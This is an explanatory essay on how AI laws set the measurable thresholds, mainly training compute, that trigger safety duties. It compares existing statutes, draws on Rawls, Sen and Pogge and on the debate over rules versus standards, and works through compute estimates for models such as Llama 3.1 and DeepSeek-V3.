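# Choosing the measurable quantities that trigger AI governance obligations

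## What a trigger is, and which numbers current laws use

At the end of 2026, the US Congress has rival proposals for a federal law on advanced artificial intelligence (AI). They differ on how many arithmetic operations must be used to train a model before safety duties apply. The *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, sets the threshold at 10^25. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the House of Representatives in July, sets it at 10^26.

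The AI models at issue are programs that get their abilities from training, which automatically adjusts a very large set of internal numbers using a large body of data. A law on such models has to specify which models and which developers it covers. Most of the laws passed so far do this by setting a threshold on a measured quantity. A trigger is the resulting condition, which imposes a duty once a model or company meets it. A trigger may use one number or combine several, as when a state law sets conditions on both the developer's revenue and the model.

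### Harm, proxy, cut-off and duty

A trigger connects four things that are easily confused, and the FRONTIER Act puts them in separate clauses. One is the harm its drafters want to prevent, which they call catastrophic risk. They define it as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, including those in which a model helps with a biological or cyber weapon or escapes its developer's control.

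Nobody can measure that risk before a model is in use, so the bill uses a proxy that is easier to measure, the amount of computation used to train the model. The cut-off is the value of the proxy above which the law applies, here 10^26 operations. The duty is what the developer must then do. Under this bill, a developer that exceeds the cut-off and certain levels of revenue and AI spending must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, comply with it, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it has complied.

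A critic of a trigger may object to only one of the four. Someone who thinks 50 casualties is too high a bar disagrees with the definition of harm, and changing the number of operations will not satisfy them. Someone who expects models trained with little compute to become dangerous doubts the proxy. A startup that objects to 10^25 operations might accept that figure if it only had to file a one-page notification, in which case its real objection is to the duty.

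### Two ways for a line to go wrong

A speed limit has the same structure. The harm is death and injury on the road, the proxy is speed, the cut-off might be 50 kilometres per hour, and the duty is to stay below it. A careful driver who does 60 on a dry, empty road breaks the rule but endangers almost nobody. The rule is over-inclusive because it binds cases like this, which pose little of the risk it is meant to reduce. Another driver who does 45 on ice, past a school as the children come out, is within the limit but more dangerous than the first. Missing a case that the rule exists to catch is called under-inclusion.

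As long as speed alone is the proxy, changing the limit mostly exchanges one kind of error for the other. A limit of 65 would allow the night driver's speed, but also that of some drivers who ought to slow down. If the limit were 40, the driver on the ice would be breaking the law, along with many harmless drivers. Reducing both kinds of error requires measuring something closer to the danger, such as speed relative to the state of the road, which is harder to check from the roadside.

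The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) raises the same problem for the term "frontier model", which lawmakers use for the small group of highly capable general-purpose models that could do unusually serious damage. Both complaints are common. In EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, argues that the threshold is over-inclusive because it is about a hundred times below the leading models and would burden developers of less capable ones. California Governor Gavin Newsom had the opposite worry when he vetoed an earlier state bill, SB 1047, in 2024. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, he feared that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the large ones the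 bill covered, or more so.

### What a law could measure

*Beyond FLOPs* (2026), a legal analysis of these definitions, lists several candidate quantities, including the number of users, what people use a system for, the number of parameters (adjustable internal numbers) in a model, and the total number of operations used to train it.

Most of the laws below use training compute, the total number of calculations performed to train a model. In training, a computer runs data through the model, compares the output with the desired output, and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers. It repeats this a vast number of times. The terminology puzzles newcomers such as academia_hack, who asked in the forum post *What's with floating point operations and AI regulations?* what a US executive order meant by "integer or floating-point operations". A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one elementary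 calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for decimals.

A chip that sustains 10^15 operations per second would need a little over 300 years to reach 10^25 operations. Ten thousand such chips working together would need about twelve days, and about 116 days to reach 10^26. The laws count total operations, regardless of how fast they are performed. The abbreviation can be confusing because engineers also use "FLOPS" for operations per second. CSIS expands the term that way at one point, though the legal cut-offs it compares are all totals.

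A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Every model gets the same tasks and is marked the same way, so their scores can be compared. A high score shows that a model is good at those tasks, but not whether it could do harm. A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do a particular dangerous or otherwise consequential thing, such as giving a would-be terrorist usable instructions for obtaining a biological weapon. The line between the two kinds of test is blurry, since an evaluation may include a benchmark.

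Deployment scale is how much people use a model, counted in users, business customers or volume of use. Unlike the quantities above, it can change from one week to the next while the model stays the same. Regulators also can't use it to learn anything about a model that the developer has trained but not released. Revenue and research spending describe the company rather than the model. A trigger based on them is called an entity-based trigger, and it can cover everything a large developer makes, including models that would each fall below a threshold for single models.

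### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

The choice of quantity should depend on what the law will do with it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) explains why. It defines a threshold as a value, set in advance, above which a developer needs additional safety measures, and distinguishes three kinds.

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute. A capability threshold is something a model can do. A risk threshold is a limit on the estimated likelihood and severity of harm. For AI, it might be a limit on how many percentage points a system may add to the chance of criminals causing a given amount of economic damage. Older industries have long used risk thresholds. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry,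 a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable.

More training compute has tended to produce more capable models, and more capable models make more kinds of harm possible. Both relationships are loose, and harm also depends on how many people want to misuse a model, how skilled they are, and how well society has prepared. Koessler and colleagues call capability an imperfect proxy for risk. They call compute a very imperfect one because it is less directly related to risk. Compute is the easiest of the three to measure, followed by capability and then risk. A developer can forecast compute early in development, and evaluators can test capability once there is a model, but estimates of risk are still highly unreliable.

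This leads them to give each threshold its own job:

| Threshold | What it may decide | What it should not decide |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Which models get further scrutiny, oversight and precautionary measures such as better security | Whether a company may go ahead with a risky training run or release |
| Capability | When a model needs additional safety measures, up to a pause | Nothing specific ruled out; the main basis for decisions at present |
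| Risk | Where to set the capability thresholds, as one consideration among several | Any high-stakes decision by itself, until risk estimates improve |

A risk threshold can help set a capability threshold. Someone first decides how much risk is acceptable. Analysts then build a risk model of how a capability could lead to harm, and use it to estimate the level of capability at which the risk would become unacceptable without safeguards. That level becomes the capability threshold. This method helps keep thresholds consistent across fields, because risk has common units, such as expected deaths, in both biology and cybersecurity. A company that sets its capability thresholds one at a time may end up tolerating far more danger in one field than in another.

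Laws could also regulate risk directly. Koessler and colleagues regard risk thresholds as ideal in theory but raise practical objections. Risk is extremely hard to estimate for a general-purpose technology, companies would have a reason to produce low estimates, and somebody would have to decide how much harm a given benefit justifies. Other thresholds don't really avoid this last difficulty, because whoever sets a capability threshold also makes a judgment about acceptable risk, but without stating it.

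Their paper is mainly about decisions inside companies, but it implies that, in law, compute is a much better basis for a duty to report or test than for a prohibition. The EU AI Act is consistent with this, even though it ties a duty to mitigate risks to a compute figure. The figure only determines which developers must look for risks, and how much they must mitigate depends on what they find. Koessler and colleagues count the act among the laws that use compute mainly as a filter.

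They also observed in 2024 that regulators had yet to adopt capability thresholds, although Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had put them in their own safety policies. Legislators have since begun trying to put them into law. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, a law firm's analysis, describes Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act, a bill that would define a frontier model by capability and give the federal government mandatory access to the models it covers. The bill would not require government approval before release. Company policies may use different terms from those above. OpenAI, for example, has called capability thresholds "risk thresholds".

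### The numbers in the laws

The principal laws with a numerical trigger for advanced models use training compute, and the two newest American ones in the table add revenue.

| Law | Quantity | Cut-off | Who is bound | Main duty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training compute | More than 10^25 operations | Providers of general-purpose models | Evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report incidents, keep the model secure | In force; these duties have applied since August 2025 |
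| US Executive Order 14110 | Training compute | More than 10^26; more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Companies developing such models | Notify the government; report on security and on adversarial tests | Rescinded in January 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Training compute and developer's revenue | More than 10^26; $500 million a year | Frontier developers, with the fullest duties on those above the revenue line | Publish a safety framework; report incidents | In force since January 2026 |
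| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Training compute and developer's revenue | More than 10^26; $500 million a year | Large frontier developers | Publish a safety framework; report incidents | Enacted; takes effect in January 2027 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Training compute | At least 10^26, set by decree | Operators of AI systems above the line | Assess and mitigate risks over the system's life; monitor incidents | In force since January 2026 |

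The California and New York figures come from CSIS, a secondary source, so anyone drafting from them should check the statutes. CSIS appears to have one date wrong, since it says SB 53 applies from January 2027, but the California law took effect a year earlier. January 2027 is when New York's law takes effect, as Mondaq reported in April 2026 in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. Drafters should also check the Korean figure, because it is set by a decree that the government can amend without a new statute.

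CSIS also treats the revenue figure as part of the basic test in California and New York, which seems too simple. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists a revenue threshold for "frontier developers" among the additions a June 2026 federal draft made to the state laws. This implies that the states defined this basic group without one. In California, at least, a developer with revenue under $500 million that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations still has some duties, though lighter ones.

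Illinois has also enacted such a law, SB 315, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). CSIS reports that SB 315 requires developers to use third-party evaluators, a requirement that legislators in California and New York put into their bills and later removed. CSIS's discussion of covered models gives no cut-off for the Illinois law, so its figures may differ from those in the table.

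Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023, no longer has legal force, but the state laws still use its threshold of 10^26. The order meant that number to apply only until the Secretary of Commerce defined the technical conditions. Its separate threshold for biological models was a thousand times lower, presumably because its drafters thought that a model trained on genetic or protein sequences could be dangerous at a much smaller size than a general one. If so, a single threshold would have been badly wrong for one group or the other.

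CSIS cites estimates by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, which in May 2026 showed three models above 10^26 operations and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. The EU's threshold of 10^25 would therefore cover about eighteen models, while a threshold of 10^26, the number California uses, would cover only three. These counts are probably too low, since developers often don't disclose their training compute and outsiders have to estimate it. EconoTimes also gives a figure of roughly 10^27 for leading models, which is hard to reconcile with only three models above 10^26.

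Across these laws, lower cut-offs come with heavier duties, even though they cover more developers who pose little danger. The EU has the lowest general cut-off, 10^25 operations, and requires more of developers than the executive order did at ten times that figure. It softens this somewhat with a lower tier, in which general-purpose models from 10^23 operations upwards carry only duties on technical documentation and copyright. The European AI Office can also designate a model below 10^25 as posing systemic risk, which lets it cover individual models that the cut-off misses.

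The American rows may not last. The FRONTIER Act was in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. According to the office of Representative Lori Trahan, who worked on the original draft with Obernolte, it would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal law (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (Baker Botts, 2026) reports that Anthropic's draft bill would also override some state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. If Congress passes either bill, the threshold it chooses, 10^25 or 10^26, could displace much of what the states have enacted.

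## Decide what a quantity must satisfy before it can ground a duty

Whatever threshold Congress chooses, a company above it may reasonably ask why regulators count computing operations, since the arithmetic itself does no harm. To answer, regulators need to explain what makes a quantity good enough to base a duty on.

Political philosophers have argued for about fifty years about what to measure when comparing how well off people are, if the result will settle what citizens can claim from one another. Some favour things that anyone can check, such as income and legal rights. Others reply that these are only means, and that a just society should look at what people can do with them. The philosophers discussed here were not writing about AI, so the comparison with AI triggers further down is not theirs. But their debate helps to separate two defences of a simple measure, that it is the right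 thing to look at and that it is the best available substitute for the right thing.

### Why Rawls does not measure satisfaction

The philosopher John Rawls makes the case for checkable measures in *A Theory of Justice* (1971, revised 1999), where he argues against utilitarianism, the view that institutions should produce the greatest total satisfaction. Suppose a tax change would make Ann worse off and Bob better off. A utilitarian needs to know whether Bob gains more than Ann loses, which requires a scale of satisfaction for each of them and a way to convert one scale into the other. Rawls doesn't think such judgements are sound just because people make them all the time, since they may rest on moral opinions, bias or self-interest. For questions of justice, he wants objective grounds that people can recognise and agree to.

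Rawls therefore compares people by primary goods, which are things a rational person would want whatever else they wanted. They include rights, liberties, opportunities, income, wealth and the social conditions that support self-respect. His difference principle judges economic inequalities by how well the worst-off group does on an index of these goods. Applying it takes much less information than summing satisfactions, because once people know which group is at the bottom, they don't have to work out how far below the others it is.

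Rawls's later essay *Social unity and primary goods* (1982) gives a further reason for wanting a public measure. Citizens of a free society have opposing ideas of a good life, so they cannot practically agree on how to compare their happiness. But they can agree that they all need roughly the same liberties, opportunities and money. They can also see whether the law protects freedom of conscience, or how incomes compare, without examining anybody's state of mind.

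In the same essay Rawls imagines one person who is content with milk, bread and beans, and another who is miserable without expensive wines and exotic dishes. If the state tried to make them equally satisfied, it would have to give more money to the second. Rawls thinks this would be unfair to the first, because adults have some control over their tastes, and people with modest ones have presumably adjusted them over the years to the income they could expect. In his view, society is responsible for providing everyone with a fair share of primary goods, and each person is responsible for deciding what to do with it. So he does not intend the share as an estimate of how happy someone is.

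Rawls's main objection to utilitarianism is that total happiness may not be the right thing to maximise, even if we could measure it perfectly. Some people enjoy seeing others with less freedom than themselves, and he thinks they have no claim to that enjoyment, however strong it is.

### Two people with the same income

Amartya Sen attacked both satisfaction and primary goods in his lecture *Equality of What?* (1979). His main example is a person with a disability. In an invented case of this kind, Maria and Tom have the same legal rights and an income of $30,000 each. Maria cannot walk, and spends $9,000 a year on a wheelchair, adapted transport and help at home. An index of primary goods rates the two as equally well off, even though Maria has only $21,000 left for everything that Tom buys with $30,000 and still cannot get into some buildings.

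Sen says this approach has an element of "fetishism". He means that Rawls treats goods as if they were advantage itself, when advantage is a relation between goods and a person. Sen doesn't think a theory can set disability aside as a rare exception, because people's needs also vary with their health, climate, location, working conditions and even body size.

Measuring satisfaction would not reliably help Maria either. The table shows what four rules would do for her, assuming she gets less satisfaction than Tom from each extra dollar. Sen claims only that this may be true of some disabled people.

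| Rule for sharing out income | If Maria is less satisfied than Tom | If Maria is as satisfied as Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Produce the most total satisfaction | She gets less than Tom | She gets less than Tom |
| Favour whoever is least satisfied | She gets more than Tom | She gets little or nothing extra |
| Favour whoever has the fewest primary goods | Nothing extra | Nothing extra |
| Favour whoever lacks basic capabilities | She gets more than Tom | She gets more than Tom |

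The right-hand column is important to Sen's argument. Maria might be satisfied because she is cheerful by temperament, has learned to expect little, or has a religion that promises a reward after death, but she still can't get up the stairs. If she has a claim to help, neither low satisfaction nor a lack of primary goods can explain that claim.

Sen proposes looking instead at basic capabilities, such as being able to move about, get enough nourishment, and take part in the life of the community. *The Capability Approach*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes capabilities as people's real opportunities to do and be what they have reason to value. Sen admits that somebody would have to decide how much each capability counts, and that the answer would depend partly on the society. He regards his proposal as an extension of Rawls's approach, since Rawls explains the importance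 of primary goods partly by what they enable people to do.

Rawls conceded some of this. In *Social unity and primary goods*, he assumes that everyone's physical and mental capacities fall within a normal range, and leaves special medical needs for later. He adds that Sen's basic capabilities might be an essential complement to primary goods for dealing with those needs.

### Pogge's defence of a resource measure

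In *Can the Capability Approach Be Justified?*, the political philosopher Thomas Pogge asks which measure could serve as a public criterion of justice, a shared standard for judging and reforming institutions. A measure might describe people's lives accurately and still be useless for this purpose.

Pogge begins by arguing that the two sides are closer than Sen suggests. One person might earn $900 a month selling fast food in San Diego, and another $910 for the same work in Alaska. Income alone puts the second person ahead, although heating and warm clothes cost far more than the extra $10. But it's easy to correct this without measuring capabilities, by subtracting what anyone would need to spend to live there. Pogge thinks a good resource measure can handle most of the circumstances on Sen's list in a similar way, including crime, pollution, and how a person's income compares with other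 people's. The two sides still disagree about whether a public standard should also adjust for each individual's body and mind.

He also objects to comparing a careful version of one approach with a crude version of the other. Most defenders of resource measures would agree that average national income is a bad measure of how well people are doing, so its flaws are little reason to favour capabilities.

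Some of his reasons for stopping at resources have to do with information. Suppose that people's pay should reflect how long and how hard they work, but not their inborn talent. Pogge writes a worker's contribution as

C = L × H × N,

where L is the time worked, H is how hard the person works and N is natural talent. An employer can estimate C and observe L, and dividing one by the other gives H × N. But nothing in the data separates H from N. A worker who contributes $20 an hour might be capable of at most $40, in which case H is 0.5, or of $100, in which case H is 0.2. If pay depended on the answer, workers would also have a reason to exaggerate their effort and hide their talent. Pogge concludes that no workable rule can reward effort and ignore talent. Rawls's theory, as he reads it, compares people by income in relation to hours worked. This seems inconsistent at first, because it takes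 account of long hours but not hard work. Pogge thinks it makes more sense as a compromise, given that hours are observable and effort is not.

A public criterion based on capabilities would also have to be very specific. People would need to agree on a list of capabilities, how to measure each one, their relative weights, and how to assess a person's endowments overall. Where people disagree about weights, Sen responds that those who accept only a rough range can still rank many cases. Pogge accepts this, but says that an institution that pays compensation has to know exactly how much to pay each person. He also worries about stigma, because the state would have to officially tell some citizens that nature had made them inferior overall.

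Some adults could not meet their most basic needs even in a very inclusive society. Pogge holds that others have a stringent moral duty to care for these adults, but that the adults themselves have no claim in justice to more resources than anyone else. Many readers will find this harder to accept than an imprecise list of capabilities.

Elizabeth Anderson defended the capability approach against Pogge in *Measuring Justice* (2010), edited by Harry Brighouse and Ingrid Robeyns. She agrees that justice needs a public criterion, and argues that capabilities can provide one because they are objective. Whether Maria can get into the polling station is a fact about her and the building that anyone can check, unlike her satisfaction. Anderson also argues that a capability measure focuses on ends and deals better with discrimination against disabled people.

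In earlier work, which Pogge discusses, Anderson counted only the capabilities people need to escape oppression and take part as equal citizens, and she required compensation only up to a threshold. This seems to address much of the complaint about specificity, because checking whether someone falls below a threshold on a short list is much easier than ranking everyone's whole life. The stigma remains, since officials would still have to classify some people as falling short.

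Pogge himself uses data about capabilities to check a resource measure. Suppose many people above the international poverty line turn out to be malnourished. If most of them live in certain countries, the method for converting the line into other currencies may be wrong. If most are women and girls, households are probably not sharing their income equally. If there is no such pattern, the line may be too low. In each case people keep income as the public measure and use the evidence about nutrition to find out what is wrong with it.

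### What carries over to AI

Rawls's argument for checkable measures applies fairly well to AI. People disagree about the danger from advanced models at least as deeply as they disagree about happiness. One legislator may expect a catastrophe within a few years while another considers the idea absurd. If both can see the developer's records, they can still agree on how many operations it used to train a model. If the trigger were an estimate of danger, they would have to settle their disagreement about the danger before applying the law.

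The argument supports using training compute only as far as people outside the company can check it. Developers often keep the figure private, so it is currently less public than income or legal rights are in Rawls's theory.

Pogge's advice about fair comparisons also applies here. A threshold of 10^25 operations should be compared with tests that evaluators could run in time, at a cost someone is willing to pay, and with results that would survive a dispute, rather than with a perfect test of whether a model is dangerous, which would clearly be better.

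The analogy fails where Rawls answers Sen. In Rawls's view, primary goods are what justice distributes. If Maria and Tom have fair shares, he can say that they have what they are owed as citizens and that the measure worked, even though their lives go differently. This may be too harsh on Maria, but it is coherent. A regulator can't say anything similar about compute, because nobody is owed a share of operations or wrongs anyone by using them. Compute is only a proxy for harm. If a model trained with 10^24 operations helps someone make a biological weapon, the regulator can't defend the law by pointing out that the developer stayed below the limit.

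Rawls distinguishes procedures that make their outcome fair from procedures that can produce a wrong one. After a series of fair bets, any resulting distribution of money is fair, because there is no separate fact about who ought to have won. A properly conducted criminal trial can still reach the wrong verdict, because the defendant either committed the crime or didn't. Rawls hopes to arrange institutions so that the distribution of goods resembles the outcome of fair bets. An AI trigger is always like the trial, because there is a fact about whether a model is dangerous and a measure can misclassify the model. So an objection like Sen's is more damaging to a compute threshold than it was to Rawls. Whoever proposes the threshold has to show that compute is related to the harm, and has to keep checking that it still is.

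However, some of Pogge's objections to more direct measures are weaker for AI. A regulator only needs to sort models into those the law covers and those it doesn't, without ranking them all or paying exact compensation for each one. The kind of partial ranking Sen describes may be enough for most models, since people with very different views about risk can agree that the most capable general-purpose model is more worrying than a spam filter. They will still disagree about models near the boundary between the two groups. Stigma is not much of a problem either. A company may lose sales if the government classifies its model as dangerous, but this does not insult anyone in the way that Pogge's letters to citizens would.

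His point about information still holds, because danger depends on facts that outsiders cannot observe and that developers may have reasons to hide. His use of nutrition data as a check suggests that a regulator could keep compute as the trigger, collect evidence from evaluations and incidents, and look for a pattern in the dangerous models that the trigger missed. If most of them were biological models, for example, the regulator could lower the cut-off for biological models and keep the general one unchanged.

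### Rules and standards

Even a well-chosen proxy will sometimes be wrong, and a regulator has to decide whether to follow it anyway. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer discusses this problem in *Playing by the Rules* (1991), where he argues that a rule relies on a feature that usually, but not always, accompanies what the rule is meant to achieve or prevent, so some over- and under-inclusion is built in.

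One of his examples is a restaurant that forbids dogs so they won't annoy customers. The ban keeps out quiet dogs and does nothing about noisy children. If the owner starts admitting any dog that seems quiet, the restaurant no longer has a rule about dogs, only a general policy against annoyance, with the owner as judge. A rule makes a difference only if people follow it in some cases where it does not serve its purpose.

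In return, a measurable threshold makes the law more predictable and less dependent on the judgement of whoever is in charge. A developer planning a training run can tell in advance whether a law with a compute threshold will cover it. It is also harder for the regulator to favour a company it likes, or for a company with good lawyers to argue its way out. These benefits disappear if every developer above the threshold can reopen the whole question of whether its model is dangerous.

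In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the economist and legal scholar Louis Kaplow compares the costs of two kinds of law. With a rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, lawmakers decide what the law requires before people act. With a standard, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed, a court or official makes much of that decision afterwards. Rules usually cost more to write because someone has to work out the answer in advance, while standards cost more to apply because drivers, lawyers and judges have to work it out each time.

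A simplified version of his argument fits in one line. If a rule costs R to write and r to apply to each case, and a standard costs S and s, then the rule is cheaper overall when the number of cases n satisfies

n > (R − S) / (s − r).

Suppose that a rule for AI models costs $2 million to write and $10,000 per case to apply, while a standard costs $500,000 to write and $110,000 per case. With these invented numbers, the two cost the same at 15 cases, and the rule costs less beyond that. According to CSIS's figures for May 2026, about eighteen models were above 10^25 operations and three were above 10^26. If each model is one case, the rule would cost slightly less than the standard at the lower threshold but more at the higher one.

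But that count leaves out most of the people who have to apply the law. Every developer needs to know whether the law covers it, including the many that turn out to be exempt. If coverage depends on a number, a small company can usually find out in minutes. If the law covered any model that posed a material risk of catastrophe, the same company might need a lawyer and a risk assessment just to establish that it had no duties. This is a good reason to decide who is covered with a rule. The case for detailed rules about what covered developers must then do is weaker, because there are few of them and their models differ.

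Kaplow also points out that rules can be complex. A speed limit could vary with the weather and the time of day. Much of the over-inclusion that people blame on rules comes from their simplicity. Lawmakers can reduce it by adding conditions, but each condition makes the rule harder to learn and apply.

### Six tests for a trigger

These arguments suggest six things to check before basing a duty on a quantity: its connection to the harm, whether someone other than the developer can verify it, whether it is available in time, what it costs to measure, how easily developers can manipulate it, and whether anyone can contest the result. For a duty meant to prevent harm, availability in time is essential. Independent verification is also essential, because otherwise the law relies on the word of the company it regulates. The other four are matters of degree.

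**Connection to the harm.** A designer needs to know what share of dangerous models the trigger covers and what share of the models it covers are dangerous. Suppose five of 100 models are dangerous, and a trigger covers 20 models, including four of the dangerous ones. It covers 80 per cent of the dangerous models, but only 20 per cent of the models it covers are dangerous. Nobody can calculate these figures for catastrophes that haven't happened, so the designer has to explain how the quantity leads to the harm and support the explanation with indirect evidence, such as evaluations and smaller incidents.

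**Public verifiability.** Anyone can check the revenue in a listed company's accounts, but some quantities can be checked only by an auditor or regulator with access to internal records. Such restricted checks can be good enough for a law, but the public then has to trust whoever does them. Access to the records also doesn't settle much if two competent people measuring the same model would get different answers.

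**Availability before the harm.** The quantity must be known before the earliest harm that the duty is supposed to prevent. A count of a model's users might be available in time to trigger a duty aimed at fraud by those users. But the FRONTIER Act also covers models that escape their developer's control, which could happen during internal testing, before the model has any customers. A trigger for that danger needs a quantity that the developer knows during training or, better, can forecast before training begins.

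**Cost of measuring.** The cost that matters is the total for everyone who has to find out whether the law covers them. A $200,000 evaluation is a small expense for a company that spends hundreds of millions on training, but it could ruin a university group that has to run it only to prove it is exempt. A cheap measure can identify such exempt groups first, so that only the remaining developers need the expensive evaluation.

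**Resistance to manipulation.** The designer should ask how a developer could change the number without changing the danger, and how much money or effort that would take. If a company avoids a threshold by building a less dangerous model, the law has worked, just as a speed limit works when drivers slow down. The law fails if the number falls and the danger stays the same. Measures often become less informative once people have a reason to influence them, a tendency known as Goodhart's law. Pogge's problem with effort and talent has a close parallel in AI, because a model's test score reflects both what the model can do and how hard the testers tried to bring it out. A regulator can't tell from a low score alone which of the two was lacking.

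**The result must be open to challenge.** Any fair procedure has to let a developer argue that the number is wrong, for instance that it used 9 × 10^24 operations and not the 1.1 × 10^25 that the regulator estimated. A developer might also argue that the number is right but the model is harmless. If the law accepts this argument too readily, it loses the predictability that Schauer values, so lawmakers should limit the grounds for it and put the burden of proof on the developer. Settling the argument also requires some evidence of danger more direct than the number. If only developers can contest a result, corrections will only remove models that the threshold wrongly covers. The European AI Office's power to designate models below 10^25 operations allows it to add models that the threshold wrongly misses.

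No quantity is likely to do well on all six. A trigger based on the harm itself would be perfectly connected to the harm, but the harm can be measured only after the duty has failed to prevent it. Measures more closely connected to the danger tend to cost more, become available later and be easier to dispute. How much expense, delay and dispute is acceptable depends on what the trigger will require the developer to do.

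### Heavier duties need a closer connection

Suppose that a duty costs c for each model it covers and prevents harm worth b if the model is in fact dangerous. If a share p of the covered models are dangerous, the duty is worth its cost when p × b is greater than c, or in other words when

p > c / b.

A duty to notify the government might cost $20,000 and provide an early warning worth $20 million if the model is dangerous, so it is worth imposing if more than one in a thousand of the covered models are dangerous. A duty to delay release for a year might cost $500 million and prevent $1 billion of damage if the model is dangerous, so it is worth imposing only if more than half of them are. These figures are also invented, but they show why a proxy that is good enough for the first duty may be far too loose for the second.

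This will not convince someone who fears a much larger disaster. If a year's delay prevented damage worth $1 trillion, the required share would fall from a half to one in two thousand, and a very loose proxy would seem to justify a very heavy duty. The formula allows this conclusion, and those who draw it may be right about the size of the harm.

But the law has an option between delaying every release above the line and doing nothing. It can use a loose proxy to decide which developers must test their models, and then use the test results to decide which releases to delay, much as Koessler and colleagues recommend for compute and capability. If the tests are reasonably good, this provides most of the protection and spares most of the harmless models. So even when the potential harms are very large, it makes sense to attach a heavy duty directly to a loose proxy only when there is no time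 for testing or the available tests are too unreliable to help.

Fairness supports the same conclusion. A company that has to withhold a model it spent years developing has a much stronger claim to be told what is wrong with that particular model than a company that loses an afternoon filing an unnecessary form. Courts make a similar distinction when they accept a parking meter reading as grounds for a small fine but hold a trial before they send anyone to prison.

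## Count training compute: the formula, the accounting rules and who can check

Even a light duty, such as notifying a regulator, needs a number that a second person could reproduce. Developers count training compute either from the size of the model and its training data or from the chips used to train it. The arithmetic takes a few minutes when the developer publishes the inputs. Deciding which computation to include in the total is harder, and checking the total is harder still for an outsider when the developer keeps the inputs private.

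### Counting from the model

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For many of these models, a simple formula gives the approximate number of operations used in training:

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model is trained on. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer this formula to developers who need to know whether the EU AI Act's thresholds apply to them, but do not explain the 6.

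The 6 in the formula is the number of operations per parameter per token. As a token passes forward through the network, the computer multiplies each parameter by an incoming number and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations. It then compares the model's prediction with the real next token and works backwards to calculate how to reduce the error. For each parameter, it calculates how the error would change if the parameter changed and how it would change if the incoming number changed. The second calculation lets it correct earlier layers too. Each calculation takes one multiplication and one addition, which brings the total to six. Adjusting the parameters adds very little, because it happens only once for each large batch of tokens.

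Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25.

This is almost four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 but well below California's 10^26. Austria's regulator RTR arrives at the same figure, according to Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*.

DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company released later the same year, needs more care. It has 671 billion parameters, but it is a "mixture of experts", a model that sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. About 37 billion parameters are active for any one token, and DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens:

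6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24.

That is about a third of the EU threshold. Someone who used all 671 billion parameters would get 6.0 × 10^25 and wrongly conclude that the model was far above the threshold. The mistake is easy to make because the Commission defines P as the total number of parameters, although it limits the formula to "dense" models, in which every token uses all the parameters.

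The formula also leaves out the work of relating each token to earlier ones in the same passage, which grows with the passage's length. *Scaling laws for neural language models* (Kaplan and colleagues, 2020), which the guidelines cite, treats this work as small if the passage has far fewer tokens than twelve times the model's width, the number of values that represent each token inside the model. Llama 3.1 405B has a width of 16,384, so the missing work is about 4 per cent of the work the formula counts for passages of 8,192 tokens, but two thirds for passages of 131,072 tokens. Meta used such long passages for only a small part of training, so the total is still about right. The Commission's guidelines state the condition with the number of parameters in place of the width, probably by mistake. Practically every modern model meets that version of the condition, even with passages long enough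 to make the formula inaccurate.

### Counting from the chips

Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compare training compute to the distance a car has travelled. The hardware method calculates this distance from speed and time:

C = N × L × H × U.

N is the number of chips, L is how long they ran in seconds, and H is the peak speed of one chip in operations per second. U is utilisation, the share of that peak speed the chips reached. It is always below 100 per cent because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip running at peak speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations. At 40 per cent utilisation, reaching 10^25 operations would take about 130,000 chip-weeks.

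DeepSeek published enough to try both methods on the same model. Its technical report gives 2.664 million chip-hours for the main training run, on H800 chips. These are a version of Nvidia's H100 for the Chinese market, with the same peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second for numbers stored in 16 bits. At full speed, the chips would have performed

(2.664 × 10^6) × 3,600 × (9.89 × 10^14) ≈ 9.5 × 10^24 operations.

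Dividing 3.3 × 10^24 by this figure gives a utilisation of about 35 per cent, which is plausible for a large training run. So DeepSeek's figures for parameters, tokens and chip-hours are at least consistent with one another.

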